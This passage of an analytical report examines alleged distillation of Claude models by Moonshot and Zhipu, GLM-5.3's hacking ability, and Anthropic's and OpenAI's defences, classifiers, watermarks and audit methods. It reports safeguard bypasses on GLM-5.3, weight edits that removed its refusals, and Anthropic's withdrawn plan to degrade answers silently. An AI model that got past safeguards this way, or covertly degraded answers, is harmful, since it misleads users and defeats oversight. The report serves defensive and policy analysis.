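That was long enough to collect a useful amount of data. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected nearly a million answers in the June window, more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. It would then have had almost five weeks to clean the answers and fine-tune K3 on them. It would have had only days to train on answers from July, though it could have kept training after the launch, because it did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July.

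That was too little time for copying from Fable 5 to account for most of what K3 can do. Pretraining a model of that size normally takes months, so Moonshot must have done nearly all of it before Fable 5 was released. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May. Nobody has confirmed this. If true, it would mean that K3 was largely built by then, though Moonshot could still have fine-tuned it on Fable 5's answers at the end.

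Anthropic's own September report does not corroborate the claim about Fable 5. It says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. It says the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus, an older line of Claude models.

Both accounts could be right. Moonshot might have reached Fable 5 through a cloud platform whose logs Anthropic cannot read, or bought other people's conversations with it. Anthropic says Moonshot also obtained reasoning traces "through other means". Kratsios's description of an internal platform suggests the government has a source other than Anthropic's logs, but he did not publish the evidence. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that Moonshot collected answers from Claude, but far less to believe that Fable 5 in particular contributed much to K3.

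The advisory's list of models doesn't help much. It names 18 that Moonshot allegedly used, including gpt-oss-20b, which Moonshot could have used without a false account because OpenAI gives away the weights.

### What a student model can reveal

Soon after the launch, a screenshot circulated in which K3 called itself Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Screenshots are easy to fake, and even if this one is real, the model may have been told to say it was Claude. A coding tool built for Claude may do this automatically, through hidden instructions to whatever model it runs.

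Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sampled K3's answers and, according to The Insider, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This is better evidence than a screenshot, which could show a single odd conversation.

There are still several possible explanations for K3 calling itself Claude. The web contains many published conversations in which an assistant says it is Claude, and a developer that trains on web pages will pick some of them up without querying Anthropic's models. This explanation could be tested by comparing K3 with other developers' models trained on similar web text. If those models rarely call themselves Claude, web pages are a poor explanation. It would also help to know how often K3 calls itself ChatGPT, since people have been posting ChatGPT's answers online for longer.

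Another possible explanation is that Claude was answering. Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly forwarded some Kimi customers' questions to Claude, so a customer who asked "Kimi" what it was might have received a truthful answer. The analysis came out before Moonshot's planned release date for the weights, so it probably relied on Moonshot's own service, where an outsider cannot tell which model is answering. Repeating the analysis on a downloaded copy of K3 would rule out forwarding.

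Even if a downloaded copy of K3 called itself Claude, the name alone would not show which version of Claude was copied. Moonshot allegedly sent 3.4 million requests to Claude before the February disclosure, and K3 could have picked up the name from training on those earlier models' answers.

The opposite result would not clear a developer either, because a developer can find and delete the teacher model's name in the training data with a simple search. According to the advisory, MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into responding as if it were a MiniMax product. If a developer succeeds at this, the answers it collects from the teacher model will already carry the student model's name.

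Similar style is weaker evidence of copying, because two models may share favourite phrases, a way of laying out answers or a habit of apologising either because one learned from the other or because both learned from the same material. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that American data companies are selling to Chinese AI developers, who may be buying many of the same practice tasks that American developers use. Models trained on the same tasks and scored in the same way can behave alike without any contact between their developers.

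In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the advisory later named the same two models as sources for Zhipu. The two accounts agree, but these were two of the leading American models that spring, so they were an obvious guess. Similar benchmark scores can't show which model another was distilled from, because unrelated models can reach the same score.

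The best evidence would come from statistical traces of particular training examples. A model tends to assign slightly higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text that wasn't in its training data. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open-weight model.

If Anthropic still has, say, 10,000 of the answers it sent to accounts it attributes to Moonshot, it could have the same version of Claude write 10,000 answers to similar questions, keep them private, and measure the probabilities K3 assigns to both sets. The probabilities should be similar if K3 only picked up Claude's general style from the web. If K3 consistently assigned higher probabilities to the answers Moonshot received, the most likely explanation would be that Moonshot trained on them. Using only answers from Fable 5 would also test the government's specific claim.

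A positive result would be strong evidence if an outsider confirmed that the two sets were comparable and that none of the answers had appeared elsewhere. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because a single example has only a slight effect on a very large model, and later reinforcement learning can weaken that effect. Zhipu also allegedly used Claude to clean and rewrite reasoning traces before training on them, which would change their wording. Neither Anthropic nor the US government appears to have published such a test for K3 or GLM-5.3.

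### GLM-5.3 and the hacking puzzles

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, starting in August. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that the company held back the weights while it completed its safety work. Zhipu has since published them.

Anthropic says Zhipu's researchers prepared for the release by turning public records of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles solved by breaking into a practice system. To solve them, Zhipu allegedly distilled the top model of another leading American developer, which Anthropic does not name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers.

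Zhipu had tried Fable 5 first. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards against hacking degraded the results until Zhipu gave up, and that Zhipu's employees then chose the other two models expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. If so, refusing dangerous requests protected Fable 5 from some distillation as well as ordinary misuse, but Zhipu went to other models instead. Anthropic can see only the requests that reached Claude, so confirming the more important part of the allegation would require the other developer's logs.

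Anthropic alleges that in an earlier campaign, over ten days in June, Zhipu rotated through 273 false accounts to extract reasoning from Opus 4.8. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through a step that cleaned the results, and it attributes more than 3 million exchanges in total to Zhipu over the same ten days. If all of these exchanges went through the 273 accounts, each account averaged about 1,100 a day, more than Alibaba's accounts averaged at their peak.

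The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, published its assessment of GLM-5.3's capabilities on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of the model, reports that CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 could fully automate attacks at a level similar to Claude Mythos.

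The change from GLM-5.2 was large. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had rated that model, released on 16 June, about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

Anthropic's tests also support this conclusion. The table combines results reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) and by Tom's Hardware.

| Model | Working attacks on Chrome's V8 engine | Full control of a vulnerable program |
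|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56 of 410 attempts | 6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 of 410 attempts | 4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Not reported | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | Not reported | 0% |

The difference between the top two models is small enough to be chance. The last column is more useful for judging the distillation claim. Opus 4.6, which Zhipu allegedly used as a grader, completed none of the tasks in that test, so GLM-5.3 can't simply have copied the ability from it. The ability might have come from the other American model or from Zhipu's own training. However, GLM-5.3 completed only four of the 100 tasks.

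GLM-5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview, although its developer had no access to that model as far as Anthropic can tell. Only approved organisations can use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against it.

Once the weights are public, restricting access to the American teacher model no longer keeps these abilities from anyone. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Users can also alter the weights so that the model stops refusing. Tom's Hardware reports that the refusal rate fell to 6 percent after Anthropic did this. Someone who would never pass Anthropic's identity checks can download the weights, although running a model of this size still takes a lot of computing power.

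### Copying or the companies' own work

Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that GLM-5.3 is "really not a distillation story". Zhipu built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says the improvement came entirely from more post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Zhipu used more practice environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. Lambert points out that a company can't distil the environments, or the systems that run them at scale, from the answers of another company's model.

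He has other explanations for the small gap between Chinese and American models. He thinks Zhipu releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so comparing public models makes the Chinese companies look closer than they are. GLM-5.3 handles only text and is probably narrower than Fable 5, which makes a high coding score easier to achieve. Zhipu also has close ties to Tsinghua University and has been developing the GLM models since 2021.

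Reinforcement learning can still involve distillation. Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests, and to judge the answers of Zhipu's own models. If that is right, Claude helped build some of the "more environments" that Lambert credits to Zhipu. A developer could do all of this without fine-tuning its model on any of Claude's answers, and the finished model would then show few of the signs that K3's critics looked for.

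Anthropic also says its own research found that distilling a frontier model's reasoning can help a student model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. That would fit the transfer experiments, in which students applied a copied skill to problems they had not seen. But Anthropic gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is or whether it holds for a student as strong as GLM-5.2 already was.

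The White House took a less alarmed view in an April memorandum, writing that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks (quoted in Lebovic, 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*). Lebovic replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of the earlier GLM-5.1. GLM-5.3, which nearly matches Mythos Preview, makes the White House's claim harder to defend. If distilled models always fall short of their teachers, GLM-5.3 must owe much of its performance to something other than distillation.

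In the same statement, Kratsios himself gave an explanation other than copying for Moonshot's results. He alleged that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules restrict in China, and had used more of them in Thailand, probably to train its models. If he is right, Moonshot had some of the best available hardware for K3. Lambert considers pretraining Moonshot's particular strength, and the dates rule out copying from Fable 5 at that stage.

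Zhipu and Moonshot probably both collected answers from American models and used them in training. Given the timing, K3 could have had a final improvement from Fable 5 and perhaps a larger contribution from older Claude models. For GLM-5.3, Anthropic alleges that Claude helped with reasoning, grading and task design, and counted more than 3.4 million exchanges over 17 days in June and July. That help could have saved Zhipu time and money. But both companies also had capable base models, a lot of computing power and people who knew how to use them. Nobody has published a comparison that separates these contributions, such as the same model trained with and without Claude's answers.

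### What penalties followed

Kratsios said in an April memorandum that the administration would explore measures to hold foreign companies accountable for large-scale distillation, according to ASIS International. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of penalties on 23 July, the day after Kratsios accused Moonshot.

As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have added any company to the Entity List, or imposed financial sanctions on one, for distillation. The Commerce Department had already added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, over alleged support for China's military modernisation. The Pentagon's June listing of Alibaba as a Chinese military company was also not for distillation.

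H.R. 8283, a bill in the House of Representatives, concerns penalties for distillation. The standard of proof in any such law is important because the evidence is much stronger for some parts of the accusation than for others. Officials could use a provider's logs to show that a company collected millions of answers through false accounts. To show that the company trained a particular model on those answers, they would need evidence from inside the company or from the model itself. Showing that the model would have been much worse without those answers is harder still, and the public evidence on K3 falls far short of showing this.

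Under the Entity List's "reasonable cause" test, officials wouldn't have to prove that Fable 5 improved K3. They could also use the alleged chip purchases to support a case against Moonshot under ordinary export rules, without addressing distillation.

A listing would make it harder for a company to buy American technology, including chips. It would not remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and Zhipu's listing did not stop it from releasing GLM-5.3. Financial sanctions could do more damage by cutting a company off from American customers and banks. They might also make American hosting companies hesitant to offer its models, even when they can use the weights without paying the developer.

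Beijing rejects the accusations. In September its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, which may help explain why no penalty has followed. Sanctions on a company as large as Alibaba could also endanger the trade truce under which the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule.

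## Anthropic's 2026 defences against distillation

Because the US has no penalties for distillation, AI companies have had to protect their models themselves. A month after Anthropic described the campaigns by Alibaba and others, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent.

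Most of Anthropic's 2026 defences against distillation protect Claude's reasoning traces, which the company considers the most valuable data for anyone trying to copy the model. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic limits where the traces can be moved, blocks requests that try to extract them, and restricts persistent abusers through bans, usage caps and charges.

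### Tying reasoning to its conversation

In a long conversation with Claude, a customer's program has to send Claude's earlier reasoning back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic gives API customers this reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which their programs can return but not read. Researchers showed in August 2026 that outsiders could still recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

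*Preserved thinking* describes a check that Anthropic introduced in response to distillation. When a developer sends a thinking block back to the API, the API verifies that the instructions, tools and messages before it have not changed since Claude produced it. If they have, the request fails. Developers can instead choose to have the API remove the block, in which case Claude answers without seeing its earlier reasoning.

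On some models, a thinking block can be used only by the account that produced it or by a linked account. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation. This restriction on thinking blocks makes it harder for banned distillers to open new accounts and continue their old transcripts.

| Model | Accounts whose earlier messages the API checks | Reasoning tied to one account |
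|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Those created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | Those created since 31 August 2026 | No |

Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning from its more advanced models to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) explain that a conversation keeps its reasoning when it moves from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, but that the API drops Fable 5.2's reasoning when the conversation moves the other way.

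The check covers customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as well as Anthropic's own, so a distiller can't avoid it by buying the same model from a cloud company. The initial exemption for older accounts was a bigger gap. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there, but the exemption made an old account more valuable to a proxy reseller. Anthropic stopped exempting older accounts with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November.

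Honest developers also edit earlier messages. A coding assistant may summarise the first hours of a long session to save space, or add a tool halfway through. Anthropic has built replacements for these functions, some still in beta, and advises developers to adapt their software. Developers can avoid the error by dropping the blocks, but Claude may then write more tokens, which the customer pays for. Users of Anthropic's own applications don't have to change anything.

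### Blocked requests, bans and bills

The second defence is a classifier that looks for direct or indirect attempts to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, it works in two stages, and Anthropic had people inside and outside the company try to get past it. In October it ran on Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic plans to add it to any future model strong enough to attract distillers.

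Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of screening in two stages, though for blocking jailbreaks rather than distillation. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first classifier can make more mistakes because it doesn't refuse requests itself. If it flagged 5 percent of honest requests and the second classifier wrongly confirmed one in a hundred of those, the system would block only 0.05 percent of honest requests. The distillation classifier may work in the same way.

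Anthropic also closes accounts in groups, using the payment, timing and wording signals that exposed earlier campaigns. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. If a reseller identifies its end customers, Anthropic can now restrict one of them without cutting off the whole reseller, and the reseller can see the restriction.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it refuses before Claude writes anything. The charge applies to three categories of refusal: biology, frontier model development, and attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic says it measures few false positives in these categories. It still doesn't charge for such refusals in other categories.

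Charging for blocked requests raises a copier's costs considerably. Suppose a copier sends Opus 5.5 prompts of 10,000 tokens to get outputs of 5,000 tokens containing Claude's reasoning. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a blocked request costs 4 cents and a successful one 14 cents. If Anthropic blocks 99 of every 100 attempts, each successful output costs about $4.10. Collecting 800,000 of them, as many examples as DeepSeek used to distil R1, would cost about $3.3 million, compared with $112,000 if blocked requests were free. A large AI company could pay that, but it would also have to send 80 million requests without losing its accounts.

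However, if a proxy reseller uses a stolen API key, the key's owner pays for blocked requests, not the copier. In November, Anthropic began testing a setting that lets customers refuse requests from network addresses they haven't approved, which makes a stolen key less useful.

Anthropic loses revenue too. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. At Opus 5.5's standard prices, each trillion would bring in between $4 million (all input) and $20 million (all output).

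### What the 90 to 99 percent measures

In a Reuters report published by The Straits Times as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic says the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The summary attached to Anthropic's post claims more broadly that the company has reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90 percent. A distiller who gives up on reasoning can still collect final answers, have Claude grade another model's work, or use it to write practice tasks, none of which would count as reasoning tokens.

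Where the true figure lies in the range also matters. If distillers previously extracted 100 billion reasoning tokens, a 90 percent reduction would leave them with 10 billion and a 99 percent reduction with 1 billion. Epoch AI estimated that distilling R1 would take around 4 billion tokens, so a copier might have enough in the first case but not in the second.

KultureGeek reports that the estimate comes from Anthropic's own measurements on its own platform and that no independent auditor has checked it. The press coverage doesn't explain how Anthropic made the estimate. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so its estimate can overstate the reduction. Suppose distillers used to take 12 billion tokens a month, of which Anthropic could see 10 billion. If the visible part fell to 1 billion and the hidden part stayed the same, Anthropic would measure a reduction of 90 percent,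 but the real total would have fallen from 12 billion to 3 billion, or by 75 percent.

Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new defences. The fall in extraction so far may therefore be due to distillers giving up early or moving to another provider. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

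An OpenAI experiment gives mixed evidence on how much it helps to hide a model's reasoning. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher's programming and defensive security work. It gave one copy the teacher's exact reasoning and the other only what a normal user sees, including summaries of the reasoning.

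After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests than the one trained on summaries. After further reinforcement learning, it kept its lead only when both students could use the largest amount of computing power tested. With less, the student trained on summaries did better. OpenAI still concludes that hiding reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. But a company that does a lot of its own reinforcement learning, as the leading Chinese developers do, may lose less from the new defences than the 90 to 99 percent figure suggests.

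### How often a flag is right

Anthropic says its system has a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. Even at that rate, many of the customers it blocks could be innocent if distillation is rare.

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests, its classifier catches 95 percent of distillation requests, and it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest ones. The 95 percent is an assumption for the example. If p is the share of requests that are distillation, then:

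share of flags that are right = 0.95p / [0.95p + 0.001 × (1 − p)]

| | 1% of requests are distillation | 0.1% are | 0.01% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation requests | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Distillation requests flagged | 950,000 | 95,000 | 9,500 |
| Honest requests flagged | 99,000 | 99,900 | 99,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 49% | 9% |

Successful defences make the classifier look worse. If distillation falls from 1 percent of requests to 0.1 percent, the share of correct flags falls from 91 to 49 percent, even though the classifier is just as good as before. It flags fewer distillation requests because there are fewer to find, but it flags about as many honest requests because nearly all requests are honest in both cases.

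Anthropic doesn't say whether its published figure is a share of requests or of accounts. It is probably a share of requests, because the classifier examines requests, and that would make it a poor guide to how many customers are wrongly blocked. If the rate were 0.1 percent and errors were independent, a program that sends 1,000 legitimate requests a day would have a 63 percent chance of at least one wrongful block each day. Real errors tend to cluster, so most customers would never see one, while a researcher who studies how models reason might see many.

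If the rate is per account, at most one in a thousand honest customers is affected, but each may lose more than a single answer. A customer whose request is wrongly blocked can usually rephrase it, though Anthropic may charge for the blocked attempt. A wrongful ban can stop a business from working. A provider can make bans more accurate than individual flags by waiting for several flags and other evidence, such as a payment card shared with hundreds of accounts, but the distiller keeps collecting data in the meantime.

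### The dispute over hidden countermeasures

A provider that suspects a request can refuse it openly or give a deliberately worse answer without telling the customer. Anthropic tried the second approach when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found the plan on page 13 of the system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic would degrade answers to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", and the change would "not be visible to the user".

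*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's list of possible methods: altering the customer's prompt before Claude received it, adjusting the model's internal signals while it ran (steering vectors), or applying a small set of extra trained weights. The company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Those percentages cover all use that the safeguard would affect, so they are not a false positive rate.

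Researchers objected at once. Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Ball worried that it could silently damage many kinds of work, including his own. If Claude gives a bad answer about a training method, a researcher needs to know whether the method is bad, Claude made a mistake, or Anthropic interfered. The same uncertainty would affect anyone who publishes tests of the model's abilities.

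Anthropic backed down within two days. WinBuzzer (2026) quotes its apology: "We made the wrong trade-off". Flagged requests would now go to the older Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice each time. Anthropic warned that visible safeguards may be easier to work around and may cause more false positives while it improves them.

Anthropic described the hidden safeguard more broadly than WinBuzzer, which calls it a defence against distillation. A university researcher who asks for help with a training program is working on model development even if she never trains anything on Claude's answers, and a distiller may send only ordinary mathematics questions. Anthropic's billing rules have separate categories for frontier model development and extracting reasoning.

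In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless advised companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. There is a good case for this, because an open refusal shows distillers which request the provider recognised, so they can change the wording and try again. If the provider subtly alters the answers instead, they may keep paying for bad data and find out only after they have trained a model on it. If they even suspect that some answers are bad, they have to check everything they collect.

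The case against altering answers is also strong. If only 9 percent of flags are right, as in the base-rate example, ten of every eleven altered answers go to honest customers. They may put subtly wrong code into a product, whereas if their requests had failed, they could have complained or used another model.

Hidden alteration also works least well on the data that distillers want most, because they can run code and check mathematical answers, and they already discard answers that fail. Bad answers are harder to spot in subjects such as law or strategy, but honest customers will struggle to spot them too. Alteration is therefore easiest to justify when other evidence has already tied an account to a distillation campaign, and a single suspicious request is a poor reason for it. Anthropic's newer measures mostly avoid the problem by returning an error or labelling the refusal.

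### Answers that spoil or mark a student

Researchers have also tried to make a model's ordinary outputs less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) adjusts the teacher model's usual token probabilities to favour tokens that should make a student model learn worse. It estimates which tokens will do this by using a stand-in for the student. Every customer gets the altered reasoning, so the provider doesn't need to identify distillers.

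*Antidistillation Sampling* tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, and compared it with ordinary random sampling, set so that the teacher was equally accurate under both. In a talk on the paper, one of the researchers gave an example in which the teacher solved 80 percent of the problems. A student trained on the teacher's ordinary reasoning reached 62 percent, and one trained on the altered reasoning reached about 45 percent. The altered reasoning lowered the student's score by more than a quarter, though the student still learned a good deal from it.

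The altered reasoning mostly looks normal but contains some strange passages. In one problem about schoolchildren and money, the model brought up a computer communication protocol. The researcher expected that someone copying the model could write filters to remove such passages. Customers who read the reasoning would also notice them, though this matters less when the provider hides the reasoning. The larger drawback is that the more strongly a provider alters the reasoning, the more likely its own model is to get the answer wrong.

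A watermark leaves the answer useful but adds a statistical pattern that someone with a secret key can detect. In a common design, the key splits the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. About 50 percent of the tokens in ordinary text are favoured ones, and watermarked text contains more. A student model that trains on enough watermarked text may pick up some of the preference, and its developer wouldn't notice.

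Even a small preference is detectable in a long enough sample. Suppose a suspected student model writes 100,000 tokens and 51 percent are favoured ones. The number expected by chance is 50,000, with a standard deviation of about 158. The student's 51,000 is more than six standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance if the tokens were independent. Because real tokens are not independent, a tester would have to remove repeated phrases and compare the result with models that had no contact with the teacher.

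Anthropic already watermarks the text of some models. Its release notes list Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 from 3 November. Anthropic says the watermark is meant to mark AI-generated content and doesn't present it as a way to detect distilled models. On Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be missing when a customer changes the token sampling settings.

A single watermark for all customers would be weak evidence of distillation, because a student model could have picked up the pattern from web pages, just as it could have learned there to call itself Claude. A separate key for a suspicious group of accounts would give better evidence, because text with that pattern would have come from those accounts. The copier could still weaken the pattern by having another model rewrite the answers. Ordinary users would probably not notice a weak watermark in a long essay, but code and short factual answers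 leave less room for a pattern because the model has few alternative words to choose from.

Methods that apply to every customer also affect people who distil openly for research. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that the Olmo models, which the research institute Ai2 publishes, learned from a mix of open and closed models. Training on altered reasoning would make such models worse, while a watermark would only reveal what they had been trained on.

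### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI published an account of its own defences on 20 November. They are much like Anthropic's, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and classifiers check requests and answers. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the API ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and drops the reasoning if someone changes an earlier message. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read this reasoning.

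Anthropic estimated how much reasoning real distillers obtained, while OpenAI measured how often automated attacks succeeded in its own tests.

| Company | What it measured | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted from Claude | 90 to 99 percent fewer |
| OpenAI | Successful attacks on reasoning from an earlier request | Down from 54.0 to 0.2 percent |
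| OpenAI | Successful attacks on reasoning from the current request | Down from 22.9 to 0.9 percent |
| Google | Prompts in one campaign against Gemini | More than 100,000 |

OpenAI's test is easier to interpret because the company knew about every attack, including those its defences missed. The attacks came from six models and adapted to the defences. But the test compared GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards with GPT-6.2 Astra under new ones, so part of the improvement may come from the change of model. The test also doesn't measure how often real distillers succeed. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, a million attempts would still succeed 2,000 times, unless OpenAI closed the accounts first.

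Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, and that the pace rose sharply over the summer. In one campaign, according to Tom's Hardware, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI had stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI says people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it isn't sure that all the operators were one group. The attempts did not necessarily succeed.

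Google's February report covers a single campaign against Gemini, so it can't show how often other attempts succeed. Google had already hidden Gemini's full reasoning, and Lambert suggests in Interconnects that it probably did so for fear of distillation.

These defences have to work wherever customers can reach the model. OpenAI found that some of the July activity moved through third-party providers, and it is still working to give its models on partners' platforms the same protections as its own products.

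## How an outside auditor could test a provider's restrictions

Most of the evidence on how well customer restrictions work comes from the companies that enforce them. An outside auditor with access to a provider's customer records and usage logs could check much of it. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an audit for a frontier model, so anyone designing one would have to borrow methods from banking and export control.

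### Fixing the rule and counting the records

An audit needs a rule precise enough that two people who apply it to the same customer get the same answer. "No Chinese customers" is too vague, because tests of location, nationality and ownership can give different results for the same person. The auditor and the provider would have to agree on which products are covered, whether a customer's own users count, and how to trace indirect ownership. They would also have to agree on dates, because restrictions can change. From 12 to 30 June 2026, for example, a government order applied to two of Anthropic's models on top of the company's own regional policy.

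Auditors also need to decide what counts as a failure. A provider that admits 1,000 barred customers and removes each within an hour has arguably done better than one that admits ten and serves them for a year, but it would look worse if auditors counted only the accounts.

A provider could defeat the audit at this stage by agreeing to a narrow rule. If the auditor tests only the country where each customer is registered, a Shenzhen company's Singapore subsidiary passes, and the provider can truthfully report that the auditor found no violations.

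The auditor then has to confirm that the account list and the logs are complete. Suppose the provider's servers processed 10 trillion tokens in a month, but the customer logs add up to 9.7 trillion. The missing 300 billion might be staff use, failed requests or an undisclosed product. That is three times what Epoch AI estimates MiniMax obtained from Claude, so the auditor can't ignore a 3 percent gap.

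The auditor can compare the account list with totals from outside the provider, such as the payment processor's statements, the cloud companies' invoices and the outside contractor's count of identity checks. Free accounts leave no payments, so for those the auditor has to rely on the server totals. A provider could hide customers by leaving them out of both the account list and the server totals. That is harder if the auditor reads the totals directly from the machines on a date the provider didn't know in advance.

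### How many customers to check

With a complete list, the auditor can recheck the identity, location and ownership of a sample of customers using fresh evidence, such as filings from a company register, instead of what the customers typed into a form.

Suppose the provider has 10 million accounts and restricted parties hold 24,000 of them, the number that Anthropic called fraudulent in February. That is 0.24 percent. Suppose also that re-verification exposes half of these, because the rest have a front man with genuine papers. Each randomly chosen account then has a 0.12 percent chance of turning out to be a violation. The chance of finding at least one in a sample of n accounts is:

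1 − (1 − 0.0012)^n

For 1,000 accounts this is about 70 percent, and for 2,500 it is about 95 percent. The provider's size hardly affects these figures as long as the sample is a small part of all its accounts. Checking 2,500 accounts would also give about 95 percent for a provider with 100 million accounts and the same share of restricted ones.

Finding a violation proves that the restriction can be evaded but gives little indication of how widely. On average, a sample of 2,500 accounts would include six held by restricted parties, and the auditor would expose three of them. From three cases, the auditor could conclude only that restricted parties probably hold between 5,000 and 70,000 accounts in total.

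Finding no restricted accounts is even easier to misread. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n contains no cases, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For a sample of 2,500 accounts, that means re-verifying every account would expose at most about 0.12 percent of them, or 12,000. If re-verification exposes half of the restricted accounts, there could be up to 24,000, so the auditor can't rule out a group as large as the one in February. If it exposes only one in ten, the limit rises to 120,000.

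The result therefore depends heavily on how good re-verification is, and the figure of one half is only an assumption. The auditor could measure the catch rate by adding test accounts with known owners to the sample. If the checkers catch 20 of 40 test accounts, the true rate is probably between a third and two-thirds. Real copiers may hide better than the people who set up the tests, in which case this estimate is too high.

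An audit can also miss restricted customers who don't answer. Suppose 125 of the 2,500 customers ignore the request for documents. Most have probably missed an email, but restricted customers have the most reason not to answer, and all six might be among the 125. A provider could make the audit look better by replacing the 125 with customers who do answer. The auditor should report the 125 as a separate group and check whether the provider lets them keep using the model.

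The auditor can find heavy users sooner by sampling requests at random instead of accounts, and checking the account that sent each one. The table compares the two methods for two of the campaigns Anthropic described. It assumes 10 million accounts, 20 requests a day from an ordinary account, and re-verification that exposes half of the restricted accounts.

| Restricted group | Checks for a 95% chance of a find, drawing accounts | Checks for the same chance, drawing requests |
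|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak: 3,500 accounts, about 860 requests a day each | About 17,000 | About 400 |
| Moonshot's relayed customers: 5,380 accounts, about 6 requests a day each | About 11,000 | About 37,000 |

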